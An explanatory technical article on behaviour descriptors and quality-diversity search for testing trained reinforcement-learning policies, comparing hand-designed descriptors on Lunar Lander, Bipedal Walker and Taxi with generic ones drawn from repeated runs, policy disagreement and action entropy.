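# Behaviour descriptors for testing reinforcement learning policies without task-specific features

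## How a trained policy is tested, and why its behaviour must be described

A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises what a decision-making program did during a run. Testers use descriptors to judge whether two failures come from the same mistake or different ones. The programs are trained by reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties to make a series of decisions, such as how to steer a car or walk a robot over rough ground. Training produces a decision rule called a policy. The policy is usually a neural network, which consists of many numerical weights rather than readable code, so testers look for faults by running it in a simulator from many starting situations. For most tasks, a person chooses which numbers to include in the descriptor. Other descriptors are computed by the same rule in every task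 and require little or no knowledge of the task.

### One task: Lunar Lander

The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* is a small two-dimensional physics simulation that many researchers use as a benchmark. A spacecraft appears at the top of the screen with a random push, and a program has to bring it down on a landing pad. At every time step the program receives eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its angle, its angular velocity, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. It then picks one of four actions: doing nothing, or firing the left, main or right engine. The reward for a step increases as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and levels out. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3. At the end, a safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts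 100.

Lunar Lander is an example of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for such tasks. The process has four parts, ⟨S, A, R, T⟩:

- S is the set of states, here the possible values of the eight numbers.
- A is the set of actions, here the four engine commands.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The program does not know it.

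A policy π is a function from states to actions. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The policy under test is the trained policy with its weights fixed. One run produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to end. The trajectory of a 300-step landing contains about 3,000 numbers, ten per step.

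A test case x is a starting situation from which the tester runs the policy. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) kept the shape of the ground fixed and let x be the force that pushes the craft at the start, given by two numbers, each between −1000 and 1000. They also fixed the simulator's randomness, so each test case yields exactly one trajectory. This makes every failure repeatable, but the tests miss any fault that appears only under another random seed. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later extended the method to runs that include randomness.

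The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passes or fails. In the 2024 work, a Lunar Lander run fails if the craft crashes or leaves the screen. This rule is separate from the reward, so a craft that lands gently a long way from the pad passes, although its score may fall well short of the 200 points that the Farama Foundation counts as a solution. A tester might want a stricter rule. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a testing tool, describes a hypothetical lander with limited fuel and an oracle that also fails it for running out. When nobody can say what the right outcome of a single run is, a tester can compare two runs instead, for instance by checking that the policy uses more thrust when gravity doubles. Test cases also differ between testers. Some testers change the weather or the traffic while the policy is driving, so that a test case is a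 sequence of disturbances. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) found that the form and meaning of a test case change from paper to paper.

A failed run is evidence against a policy only if another policy could have passed. If the first push is so hard that no sequence of engine firings can save the craft, the policy is not to blame for the crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs a second, independently trained policy on the failing test cases and keeps only those where the second policy succeeds. This check is conservative, since it also discards solvable cases on which both policies fail. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several policies to select test cases that are challenging for policies in general.

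### Many failures, few mistakes

Suppose a push of (400, −200) makes the craft land on the edge of the pad and tip over. A push of (401, −200) will very likely end the same way, and so will hundreds of similar pushes. A search that keeps altering the failures it has already found can therefore collect thousands of failures from which the developer learns about only one flaw.

Kang and colleagues measured how far this goes in practice. They compared five methods of fuzz testing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and added plain random testing. Each method had 12 hours per task, and they repeated everything five times. In one task a policy drives through a city in the simulator CARLA, where 66 numbers set the route, the weather and the other vehicles. They counted two crashes as distinct if either the start or the trajectory differed. Their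 reason was that a car may hit one obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two different flaws, say misjudgment and slow response. The rule also lets near-copies through, so they sorted the crashes into groups of similar ones as well, once by test case and once by trajectory. The averages for CARLA were these:

| Method | How it chooses test cases | Crashes | Groups of test cases | Groups of trajectories |
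|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | alters earlier ones, with little computation | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | keeps one per kind of behaviour | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | draws them from a generative network | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | draws them at random | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | favours situations that a second network predicts badly | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | cuts short the runs that resemble earlier ones | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

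MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing, but its crashes fell into two groups, while those from random testing fell into six. This difference is fairly reliable, because neither group count varied much between repeats. The order in the middle of the table is less certain, because CureFuzz's count of trajectory groups had a relative standard deviation of 71 per cent. Two is also the lowest count in the study, and every method produced two groups on the simplest task, so it may be the fewest the grouping procedure can produce.

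The groups may correspond to different mistakes, though the evidence is thin. Kang and colleagues looked at four falls of BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. Two falls from one group were forward falls after unsteady footing at low speed, and two from another group were backward falls after a failed recovery.

Varied starting situations do not guarantee varied failures. SeqDivFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker came from 8 groups of test cases but formed only 2 groups of trajectories. G-Model shows the opposite on CARLA, with 2 groups of test cases and more than 10 groups of trajectories. The tester has to describe what the policy did to know how many kinds of failure there are.

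Mazouni and colleagues give three reasons to care about fault diversity, meaning how many different kinds of failure a test campaign reveals. Varied failures help to improve the policy, they show the range of wrong decisions it can make, and their diversity can serve as a measure of coverage, which is hard to get for a neural network. Kang and colleagues provide some support for the first reason. They used the crashes to repair the policies, and methods that aim at diversity led to the largest gains in robustness.

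### From a trajectory to a few numbers

A behaviour descriptor is a function b that takes a trajectory and returns a vector of k numbers, where k is usually small. Some descriptors take several trajectories of one test case at once. The behaviour space is the set of values a descriptor can take. Other names for descriptors include "behavior characteristics" and "feature descriptors", while *pyribs* (Tjanaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library, uses "measures" instead.

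For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues described behaviour by the craft's horizontal position and vertical velocity when it first touches the ground. If the craft leaves the screen, they used the last values before it did. This reduces 3,000 numbers to two. A grid then divides the possible pairs of values into cells, and two crashes count as the same behaviour if they fall in the same cell. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (2024) uses the same pair, with positions from −1 to 1, velocities from −3 to 0 and a grid of 50 by 50, which makes each cell 0.04 wide and 0.06 high.

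Most of the trajectory does not affect the descriptor. Two runs with the same descriptor can differ completely in the craft's tilt, the fuel it burned, the path it took and everything after the first touch. The descriptor omits these details deliberately, because keeping every detail would make every run unique and bring back the problem of near-copies. Whoever designs a descriptor must therefore decide which differences between runs it should record.

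### Searching for a different failure each time

Quality diversity, or QD, is a family of search methods that keep the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. Mazouni and colleagues adapted it to testing. Write τₓ for the trajectory that the policy produces from test case x, and G(x) for the total reward along it. The aim is then, for every point b in the behaviour space, to find

the x that minimises G(x), subject to b(τₓ) = b.

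For each way the policy can behave, the search looks for the start that produces that behaviour with the worst score. An exact answer would need infinite memory because the behaviour space is continuous, so practical methods keep a finite archive of test cases.

The best-known method is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, cut the behaviour space into a grid and allow one solution per cell. For testing, the search begins with random test cases (1,000 of a budget of 5,000 in the 2024 work) and then repeats these steps:

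1. Pick a test case from the archive.
2. Alter it slightly. In Lunar Lander this means nudging the initial force and clipping it to the allowed range.
3. Set the simulator to the new test case and the fixed seed, and run the policy to the end.
4. Compute the descriptor, the total reward and the oracle's verdict.
5. Find the cell for that descriptor. If the cell is empty, the new test case goes in. If not, the test case with the lower reward keeps the cell and the other one drops out.

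Suppose the craft comes down at position 0.10 with a vertical velocity of −0.40 in a parent test case, and at 0.31 with a velocity of −1.25 and a total reward of −120 in its altered copy. If the cell for the copy's landing holds a test case with a reward of −35, the copy replaces it. The parent stays in the archive because it occupies a different cell. After the last run, the tester collects every test case in the archive that has a failing verdict.

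The search compares runs by reward because a verdict is only pass or fail and doesn't show how close a passing run came to failure. Reward is an imperfect substitute because step 5 ignores the verdict, so a low-scoring pass can in principle replace a higher-scoring failure in the same cell. Two quite different failures can also share a cell if the descriptor doesn't distinguish them, and the archive then keeps only one.

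Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because nothing can fill it, or because the search failed to find something that would. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that QD testing missed some failures in Cart Pole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. These failures begin with the cart almost at rest near position −0.9, and extra test cases hardly helped to find them. So it is still useful to vary the starting situations as well as the behaviours.

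Novelty search, an older relative of MAP-Elites, has no grid and ignores the reward. It scores a test case by the mean distance from its descriptor to the k nearest descriptors already on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(b(τₓ), b₁) + … + dist(b(τₓ), bₖ)]

A high score means the run fell in a thinly populated part of the behaviour space. If the score passes a threshold, the test case joins the archive, and the search continues from the most novel test cases. Mazouni and colleagues set k to 3 and the threshold for Lunar Lander to 0.005, so a landing at distances 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011 from its three nearest neighbours scores 0.007 and joins the archive. Novelty search is useful for testing because it doesn't need a measure of how near a run came to failing, and testers often have no good one. In the 2024 experiments, however, its results varied more between repeats than those of MAP-Elites.

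### The policy stays fixed and the start varies

QD did not begin as a testing method, and in reinforcement learning its solutions are usually policies. The ICAROS lab, which develops the pyribs library, explains this with a lunar lander too: one solution descends vertically like a rocket, and another cruises in like a space shuttle. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* fills its grid of touchdown positions and velocities with different lander controllers. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a compact population of policies together, using a reward that depends on the whole population, so that the policies perform well and behave differently from one another.

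Testing instead keeps one policy fixed and searches over the situations in which it starts. The ICAROS lab has also done this, using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. A simulated human and a robot keep the same policies while the search changes the kitchen, and the descriptor records how they divide the work and how long the human stands idle. In some kitchens they share the work equally, and in others the human does all of it.

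Mazouni and colleagues see the reversal as an advantage, since a starting force has no behaviour of its own and the tester can describe the policy's behaviour with descriptors from the QD literature. The function b takes a trajectory and works the same way whether a new policy or a new start produced it. It is less certain that the descriptors still separate the trajectories. A population of controllers will include some that fall fast and some that drift in sideways, so their touchdowns spread over much of the grid. A single well-trained policy steers almost every start towards a soft landing near the pad, so most test cases may fall into a few cells. An empty cell can then mean a landing that is physically possible but that this policy never makes.

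The starting position can also affect the descriptor. For example, a robot in a maze might be described by its final position. Different final positions reflect different behaviour if all the policies start from the same place. But if the tester varies the starting position and keeps the policy fixed, the robot may make the same wrong turn each time and still finish in different places.

One way around both problems is to sort the test cases by their own features. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, tested TiZero, a policy that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. They placed the players and the ball, altered the placements, and assigned each test case to one of 160 cells according to the ball's position. Each cell kept the test case with the highest regret, rather than the lowest reward. Regret is the gap between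 what a reference policy achieved from that start and what TiZero achieved. High regret means that another policy did better from the same position, so this choice also guards against hopeless starts. The search found own goals, weak play near the opponent's goal and a poor grasp of the offside rule. But the ball's position describes the test case, not how the policy behaved in it. The search can therefore fill many cells with the same mistake, and it keeps only one of two different mistakes when their test cases share a cell.

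### Steering, measuring and explaining

Testers ask three different things of a descriptor, and one that does well at the first may do badly at the others.

When the descriptor guides the search, the tester needs its value after every run, thousands of times in all, so it has to be quick to compute. It also has to stay fixed during the search, because if the function changes partway through, every test case in the archive may belong in a different cell. Small changes to a test case should also occasionally move it into a new cell, or the search will make no progress by altering test cases from the archive.

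Measuring a finished test suite is less demanding, because the tester can compare all the trajectories together once they are in. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) groups the recorded runs, counts the groups that contain failures, and checks how evenly the failures spread over them. Here it matters more that the measure is independent of the search method than that it needs little computation. MAP-Elites is designed to fill the cells of its own grid, so a count of filled cells in that grid favours it over any method that never used the grid. Mazouni and colleagues reported such counts, but also compared the states in which the runs ended so that their conclusions would not rest on the descriptor alone.

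An explanation has to make sense to a person. "Touched down left of the pad, falling fast" gives a developer a starting point for debugging, and it can be read directly from the two numbers for Lunar Lander. The football grid is equally readable. The trajectory groups of Kang and colleagues were not, and it took heatmaps of how each input had influenced the robot's decisions to show that one group fell forwards and the other backwards. Even if a vector from a neural network separates failures very well, the developer may still have to replay the runs to find out what went wrong.

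## Descriptors designed by hand for one task

In their 2024 experiments, Mazouni and colleagues used only descriptors that were each designed by hand for a single task. They tested one trained policy in each of Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Taxi. Later work on generic descriptors starts from these results and has to find comparably varied failures with less knowledge of the task.

### Three tasks and their descriptors

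The Lunar Lander descriptor consists of the craft's horizontal position and vertical velocity when it first touches the ground. It comes from a tutorial that the ICAROS lab published in 2021 for the pyribs library. The tutorial aimed to find different landing controllers, so the descriptor was not designed for finding failures, and it misses anything that happens after first contact. For example, if a craft touches down gently beside the pad, slides towards it and then tips over, the descriptor records only the gentle touchdown.

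In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground, and the policy sets the speeds of the motors at its hips and knees. Mazouni and colleagues wrote each test case as a list of 15 whole numbers from 0 to 3. Each number places a stretch of flat ground, a pit, some steps or a stump, which makes about 1.07 billion possible courses. The obstacles stand far enough apart for an ideal policy to pass them all, so every failure is avoidable in principle. A run fails if the robot's body hits the ground. The descriptor averages two quantities over the T steps of the run:

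b(τ) = ( (d₁ + … + d_T)/T , (h₁ + … + h_T)/T )

Here dₜ is the robot's position relative to the goal at step t, and hₜ is the angle of its hull, the body above the legs. Averaging discards the order of events, so a robot that leans forward by 0.3 radians for half the run and backward by 0.3 for the other half has the same mean angle as one that stays upright. A fall also has little effect on the mean. If the hull tilts by one radian during the last 20 steps of a 400-step run, the mean changes by only 0.05 radians, so the descriptor mostly reflects how the robot walked before it fell.

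In Taxi, a much simpler task, a taxi moves from square to square on a map, picks up a passenger and drops them off at their destination. The standard map has 5 by 5 squares, and Mazouni and colleagues enlarged it to 18 by 13 so that a tester could not just list every state. A test case sets the starting square, the passenger's position and the destination. The policy has six actions: four directions, pick up and drop off. It fails if it drives into a wall or does something illegal, such as dropping off a passenger when the taxi is empty. The descriptor counts the actions up to the pick-up and the actions from then until the drop-off. For a policy that drives sensibly, both counts depend mainly on the distances between the three places, so the descriptor reflects the test case more than the policy's decisions.

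### The comparison

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and MDPFuzz, neither of which uses a descriptor. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer that favours test cases leading to unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method ran 5,000 tests per task. MAP-Elites and MDPFuzz used random test cases for the first 1,000, and novelty search ran 50 rounds of 100. The researchers then put the results of all four methods into the same kind of 50-by-50 grid so that the counts were comparable.

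The researchers repeated every experiment with 10 random seeds and reported medians. The seeds changed only the search, so the repeats show how reliable each method is on the one policy tested for each task. The ranking might be different for another policy on the same task. The Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker policies came from a public collection of trained models, while the Taxi policy was the researchers' own.

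They measured three things. The first was the number of different test cases that failed, a count that includes near-copies. The second was the number of filled cells, and separately the number of cells that held at least one failure. The third was how widely the final states of the runs were spread, which does not depend on the descriptor. The table shows the results for failures, relative to random testing:

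| Task | What was counted | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | failing test cases | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Lunar Lander | cells with a failure | 189% more | 138% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | failing test cases | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Bipedal Walker | cells with a failure | about the same | about the same | about the same |
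| Taxi | failing test cases | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Taxi | cells with a failure | about the same | about the same | about the same |

Quality diversity did best on Lunar Lander, where MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, spread over nearly three times as many cells. Its lead in cells began after about 2,000 tests. The number of failures per cell was almost the same for both methods, so MAP-Elites may have found more kinds of failure simply because it found more failures. Checking this would require drawing the same number of failures from each method and counting the cells again.

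MDPFuzz's weak result on Lunar Lander may be due more to its settings than to its lack of a descriptor. Its developers had studied those settings on several tasks, including Bipedal Walker, but Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the settings suited Lunar Lander badly. The settings for novelty search, by contrast, came from a preliminary study and differed between tasks.

On Bipedal Walker, novelty search found 56 per cent more failures than random testing, but its failures filled no more cells. The descriptor records only mean distance and mean hull angle, so it is not enough on its own to tell whether the additional failures repeat known mistakes or differ in ways it does not capture.

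Taxi is the task where searching for diversity did harm. Only MAP-Elites beat random testing, by a small margin, while novelty search and MDPFuzz both found roughly a quarter fewer failures than random testing. Mazouni and colleagues point out that MDPFuzz was built for complex tasks, which Taxi is not. The descriptor may explain novelty search's result, because it leads the method to look for trips of unusual length, which are not necessarily more likely to end with the taxi hitting a wall.

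The methods differed less in how many cells they filled in total, counting both successes and failures. MAP-Elites filled 7 per cent more cells than random testing on Taxi and 14 per cent more on Lunar Lander. Novelty search filled 20 per cent more than random testing on Lunar Lander but otherwise matched it. Novelty search also depended heavily on its random starting population, so Mazouni and colleagues recommend methods such as MAP-Elites that consider quality as well as novelty.

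### Where the runs ended

Mazouni and colleagues measured the spread of the final states by averaging the distance from each one to the three nearest final states from the same method. A large average means that the runs ended in widely different states.

On Lunar Lander this measure contradicts the cell counts. The failures that the quality diversity methods found ended up to 30 per cent closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the policy first touched down in many different places, then moved towards the pad and hit the same edge of the landscape with the craft's body. MDPFuzz showed the reverse, with similar first touches but failures that ended about 10 per cent further apart. Mazouni and colleagues conclude that final states alone are not enough to cover diverse faults, and that behaviour spaces help. But their explanation can also count against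 the descriptor, because if dozens of landings all fail on one edge, a developer may have only one mistake to fix even though the failures fill dozens of cells.

The 30 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because the measure shrinks when a method finds more failures. If three times as many points are scattered over the same flat area, the average distance to the nearest neighbours falls by about 42 per cent. MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, so the larger number of failures could by itself account for the whole drop. Comparing samples of equal size would remove this effect.

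On Taxi, MDPFuzz's final states were 40 per cent further apart than those of random testing, and the final states of its failures were up to 50 per cent further apart. The number of tests cannot explain the 40 per cent difference, since every method ran the same number. MDPFuzz found the fewest failures on Taxi, but its final states were among the most varied. It had no such lead in cell counts, probably because two trips of equal length in opposite corners of the map share a cell. Towards the end of the test budget, novelty search's failures were as spread out as MDPFuzz's, but its results were unstable. On Bipedal Walker, novelty search's final states were about 7.5 per cent further apart than those of random testing.

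### Four descriptors for the same robot

The Bipedal Walker descriptor goes back to Gupta, Aubert-Kato and Cazenille (2020), who used the task to compare MAP-Elites with a training method that rewards curiosity. They drew up a list of quantities, each averaged over a run:

- distance, the robot's position relative to the goal
- hull angle
- torque, the force applied at the hip and knee joints
- jump, which records when both legs are off the ground at once
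- the angles of the hip and knee joints
- the speeds of the hip and knee joints

Any two of these make a descriptor, and the choice could change the results of a test campaign. Mazouni and colleagues therefore repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with three other pairs from the list.

MAP-Elites found more failing test cases than random testing with all four pairs, by about 11.5 to 30 per cent depending on the pair. Novelty search was far more sensitive to the choice of pair. It found about 90 per cent more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20 per cent fewer with another.

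The difference arises because the two methods select runs by different criteria. MAP-Elites favours low rewards, and a robot that falls loses 100 points, so the search moves towards failures whatever the cells stand for. Novelty search selects runs by the descriptor alone, so it collects falls if unusual values tend to occur in runs that end in a fall, and odd but successful walks if the unusual values occur mostly there.

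The choice of pair had much less effect on the number of different kinds of failure found. With each of the four pairs, no method filled clearly more failing cells than random testing, and MDPFuzz filled about 10 per cent fewer on average. The pair that nearly doubled the number of failures found by novelty search did not clearly increase the number of kinds. MAP-Elites filled about 8 per cent more cells overall with two of the pairs. With every pair, the final states from novelty search were 8 to 12 per cent further apart than those from random testing.

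All four descriptor pairs in the MAP-Elites experiment came from one list that people had compiled for this robot, so the results don't show that any descriptor will do. Mazouni and colleagues write that MAP-Elites seems efficient as long as the behaviour space captures diversity, which they assume it does here because the descriptors are meaningful. They did not try a pair with no sensible connection to walking, such as two arbitrary mixtures of the robot's inputs. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the lead over random testing came from the descriptor and how much from the preference for low rewards.

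Even a sensible list of descriptors can contain features that largely repeat each other. Cazenille (2021), in *Ensemble Feature Extraction for Multi-Container Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, ran MAP-Elites with distance and hull angle as the only descriptor. The correlation between the two averaged 0.58 in absolute value over 20 repeats, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After 10,000 random starting solutions and 100,000 further evaluations, the search had filled only 44 per cent of the grid's 2,500 cells. When two features are correlated, solutions lie in a band across the grid, and many of the cells outside the band may be impossible to fill. In a second experiment with four pairs at once, the grids for the two legs looked like mirror images, which suggests that their joint angles carry much the same information.

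Cazenille also notes that distance and hull angle are directly related to the reward, since the robot earns points for moving forward and keeping its hull stable. In testing, a robot that falls early ends its run far from the goal with a low total reward, so failures may cluster in one part of the grid. This could be one reason why 30 per cent more failures filled no additional cells. The comparison is indirect, however, because Cazenille's archive held many different controllers, each limited to 300 steps, while Mazouni and colleagues tested a single trained policy.

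### What the designer has to know

Each of the three descriptors amounts to only two numbers, but someone had to make several decisions to arrive at them. All of these decisions drew on knowledge of the task:

| Decision | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variables matter | horizontal position and vertical velocity | position relative to the goal and hull angle | number of actions in each half of the trip |
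| When to read them | at first ground contact | at every step, then averaged | at the pick-up and at the drop-off |
| What limits the values | width of the screen, speed of a fall | length of the course, possible tilt of the hull | size of the map and its walls |
| How many cells | 50 by 50 | 50 by 50 | 50 by 50 |
| What to do in special cases | the craft never touches the ground | none, since every run has an average | the run fails before the pick-up or drop-off |

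The choice of variables is the most obvious of these. The Farama Foundation's Lunar Lander has eight state variables, which allow 28 different pairs, and Bipedal Walker has 24, which allow 276. The designer can also use variables outside the state, as Gupta and colleagues did with torque. Researchers who work on similar robots choose different variables. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes Walker2D, another simulated two-legged robot, by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. That descriptor distinguishes a hop from a shuffle, but it does not directly record whether the body leans forwards or backwards.

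Designers can agree on the variables but choose different ranges for them. The Lunar Lander grid in *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* extends to a vertical velocity of −3, while *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* stops at the speed of free fall, which is about 2. If a craft rarely falls faster than that, a third of the first grid will stay nearly empty however good the search is. But in testing, the initial push can drive the craft downwards, so a range that suits ordinary landings may be too narrow. Depending on the implementation, the software then either puts runs outside the range in the outermost cells or discards them. To set the limits well, the designer needs to know how the policy behaves from these starting conditions, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

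The descriptor given to a craft that never touches the ground can matter more in testing than in training. When a craft leaves the screen, Mazouni and colleagues use its last values, which separates flights off the left edge from flights off the right. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* assigns (0, 0) to every run without contact. Both numbers range from −1 to 1, so a craft that hits the middle of the screen at half the speed of free fall gets the same descriptor. This does little harm in training good landers, because they nearly always reach the ground. But if a tester counts leaving the screen as a failure, MAP-Elites would put all such flights in the same cell as a hard landing near the pad and keep only one run from that cell.

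The number of cells determines how different two failures must be to count separately. Mazouni and colleagues used a 50 by 50 grid for all three tasks, although the tasks have little in common. With 5,000 tests and 2,500 cells, there are two tests per cell on average. A 100 by 100 grid would have twice as many cells as tests, and near-copies would more often count as different behaviours. A 10 by 10 grid would merge many failures that a developer might want to see separately. In Taxi, both descriptor values are whole numbers, and the longest possible drive on an 18 by 13 map without walls is 29 moves, so the map largely determines how many cells are useful.

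For novelty search, the designer must choose a threshold that suits the descriptor's units. Mazouni and colleagues set it to 0.9 for Taxi and 0.005 for the other two tasks. Suppose a Taxi run takes 12 actions to reach the passenger and 20 more to reach the destination. If the record doesn't yet contain the pair (12, 20) and the three nearest pairs are each one action away, the novelty score is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, and the test case joins the archive. If the record contains the pair once and the next two nearest pairs are one action away, the score is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67, and the test case stays out. With the Lunar Lander threshold of 0.005, both test cases would join, and the archive would fill up with trips of the same length.

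None of this work carries over to a new task. A tester who moves from Lunar Lander to a warehouse robot has to choose the variables, the moment, the ranges, the cells and the special cases again, before knowing how the policy fails. Mazouni and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by proposing generic or learned behaviour spaces to reduce this effort. In their 2026 follow-up, they built a generic space by running each test case several times.

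## Descriptors from repeated runs, disagreement and the policy's confidence

A tester can check how settled a policy's behaviour is from a given start without using task-specific features such as landing speed or hull angle. The tester can measure how much repeated runs of the policy differ in how they end, how much several policies for the same task differ in the routes they follow, and, if the policy assigns a probability to every action, how strongly it favours one. The rule for computing each measure is the same in any task, but each needs a different kind of access to the policy.

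### Running one policy several times

The generic behaviour space that Mazouni and colleagues built in 2026 depends on randomness, which they had switched off in their 2024 experiments. In the new study, they compared two QD optimisers with an existing testing framework in three environments. The optimisers found more diverse faults without finding significantly fewer, and the researchers concluded that QD does not necessarily need domain knowledge. They also examined how much the results depend on how the space is defined and on the number of runs per test case. QD's advantage was narrower than in 2024, when MAP-Elites also found more failures than MDPFuzz on every task.

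Randomness in repeated runs can come from the environment or the policy. In Frozen Lake, a small benchmark, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. On slippery ice, it moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips to one side or the other with probability 2/3. A policy can add randomness by sampling each action from its action probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. If both the environment and the policy are deterministic, repeated runs add no information.

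Randomness also changes what counts as a failure. In *ProbTest* (2025), a paper on testing programs that involve chance, one requirement is that a Frozen Lake policy stays out of the holes with probability 0.99. A single fall does not violate this requirement, so the tester has to estimate how often the policy falls. A few runs give only a rough estimate. For example, a policy that fails one time in ten from a given starting state will pass five runs in a row 59 per cent of the time.

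One simple way to summarise repeated runs is by the spread of their total rewards. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, use the term "policy reproducibility" for this spread. They point out that infinitely many distributions of reward have the same mean, so the mean alone can hide large differences in reliability. Their aim was to compare policies, but a tester could compute the same spread for each start of a single policy. Suppose a lander flies in gusty wind, and six runs from each of four starts give these total rewards:

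| Start | What happens | Total rewards | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always lands, but off the pad | 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105 | 100 | 3.1 |
| B | lands well or crashes, depending on the wind | 250, 250, 250, −50, −50, −50 | 100 | 150 |
| C | always falls too fast | −122, −121, −120, −120, −119, −118 | −120 | 1.3 |
| D | always tips over after landing | −122, −121, −120, −120, −119, −118 | −120 | 1.3 |

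The spread separates A from B, which have the same mean. Neither the spread nor the mean separates C from D, although falling too fast and tipping over are different mistakes. The mean would also be an awkward second descriptor for MAP-Elites, because the search already uses reward to decide which test case to keep in each cell. If the cells also represent levels of reward, the test cases competing for a cell will differ little in reward.

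A large spread also doesn't show that the policy is at fault. A start beside a hole in Frozen Lake produces mixed outcomes under almost any policy because the ice is slippery. *IxDRL* (2023), a paper on a toolkit for examining trained agents, describes separate measures for two possible causes of a large spread. "Stochasticity" estimates how random the environment is at a given point, and "familiarity" estimates how uncertain the agent is because it has had little experience there.

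### Running several policies once each

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, the multiple runs come from different policies. Jørn Eirik Betten and his co-authors fix the simulator's randomness and have each policy always take its most likely action, so any variation between runs comes from differences between the policies.

They used four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games, and trained more than 100 policies for each with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. They ranked the policies by reward and divided the best ones alternately between two sets, so that both were about equally strong. They used a set of 15 policies to select the test cases and a set of 20 to evaluate the selection. The policies differ because training involves chance. According to *Unlocking the black box*, an article from Simula, the research laboratory where Betten works, developers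 create such variety anyway while building an agent.

All 15 policies run each candidate test case once, and a run fails if the game ends within ten steps. The difficulty of the test case is the share of policies that fail. If all 15 fail, the difficulty is set to zero because the test case may be unsolvable, so the highest possible score is 14/15. Such test cases are common. In Space Invaders, at least one policy in the set could pass the test case in only about 40 per cent of the failures that MDPFuzz had found for the best policy.

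The same 15 runs also provide a descriptor with two numbers. The first is the average variance between the observations the policies receive, which reflects how differently they play from this starting state. The second is the average entropy of their action probabilities in that state, which reflects how uncertain their first action is. An archive like that of MAP-Elites keeps the most difficult test case in each cell.

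*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* defines both numbers in words. With m policies, n numbers in each observation and T steps, one way to write them is:

V(x) = the mean, over all steps t and all components i, of Var( oₜᵢ⁽¹⁾, …, oₜᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ )

H(x) = (H₁ + … + Hₘ)/m, where Hⱼ = −[ πⱼ(a₁|s₀) ln πⱼ(a₁|s₀) + … + πⱼ(a_K|s₀) ln πⱼ(a_K|s₀) ]

Here oₜᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is component i of the observation that policy j receives at step t, and πⱼ(a|s₀) is the probability that policy j gives to action a in the starting state s₀. K is the number of actions. The verbal definition does not specify how to compare a run that ends after four steps with a longer one, and this formula assumes that all runs last T steps.

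The variance depends on how the environment encodes its observations. If the observation gives a paddle's position as a number and three policies have moved it to 2, 5 and 8, the variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. MinAtar instead represents the game as a 10 by 10 grid of yes-or-no entries for each type of object. If 5 of 15 policies have the paddle in a particular square, the variance of that entry is 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22. Two paddles in neighbouring squares differ in as many entries as two paddles at opposite ends of the screen. With this encoding, the variance therefore reflects that the policies have separated, but not how far apart they are.

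Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. For two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 it is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 it is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the highest possible value for two actions. A policy that is certain of one action has an entropy of zero.

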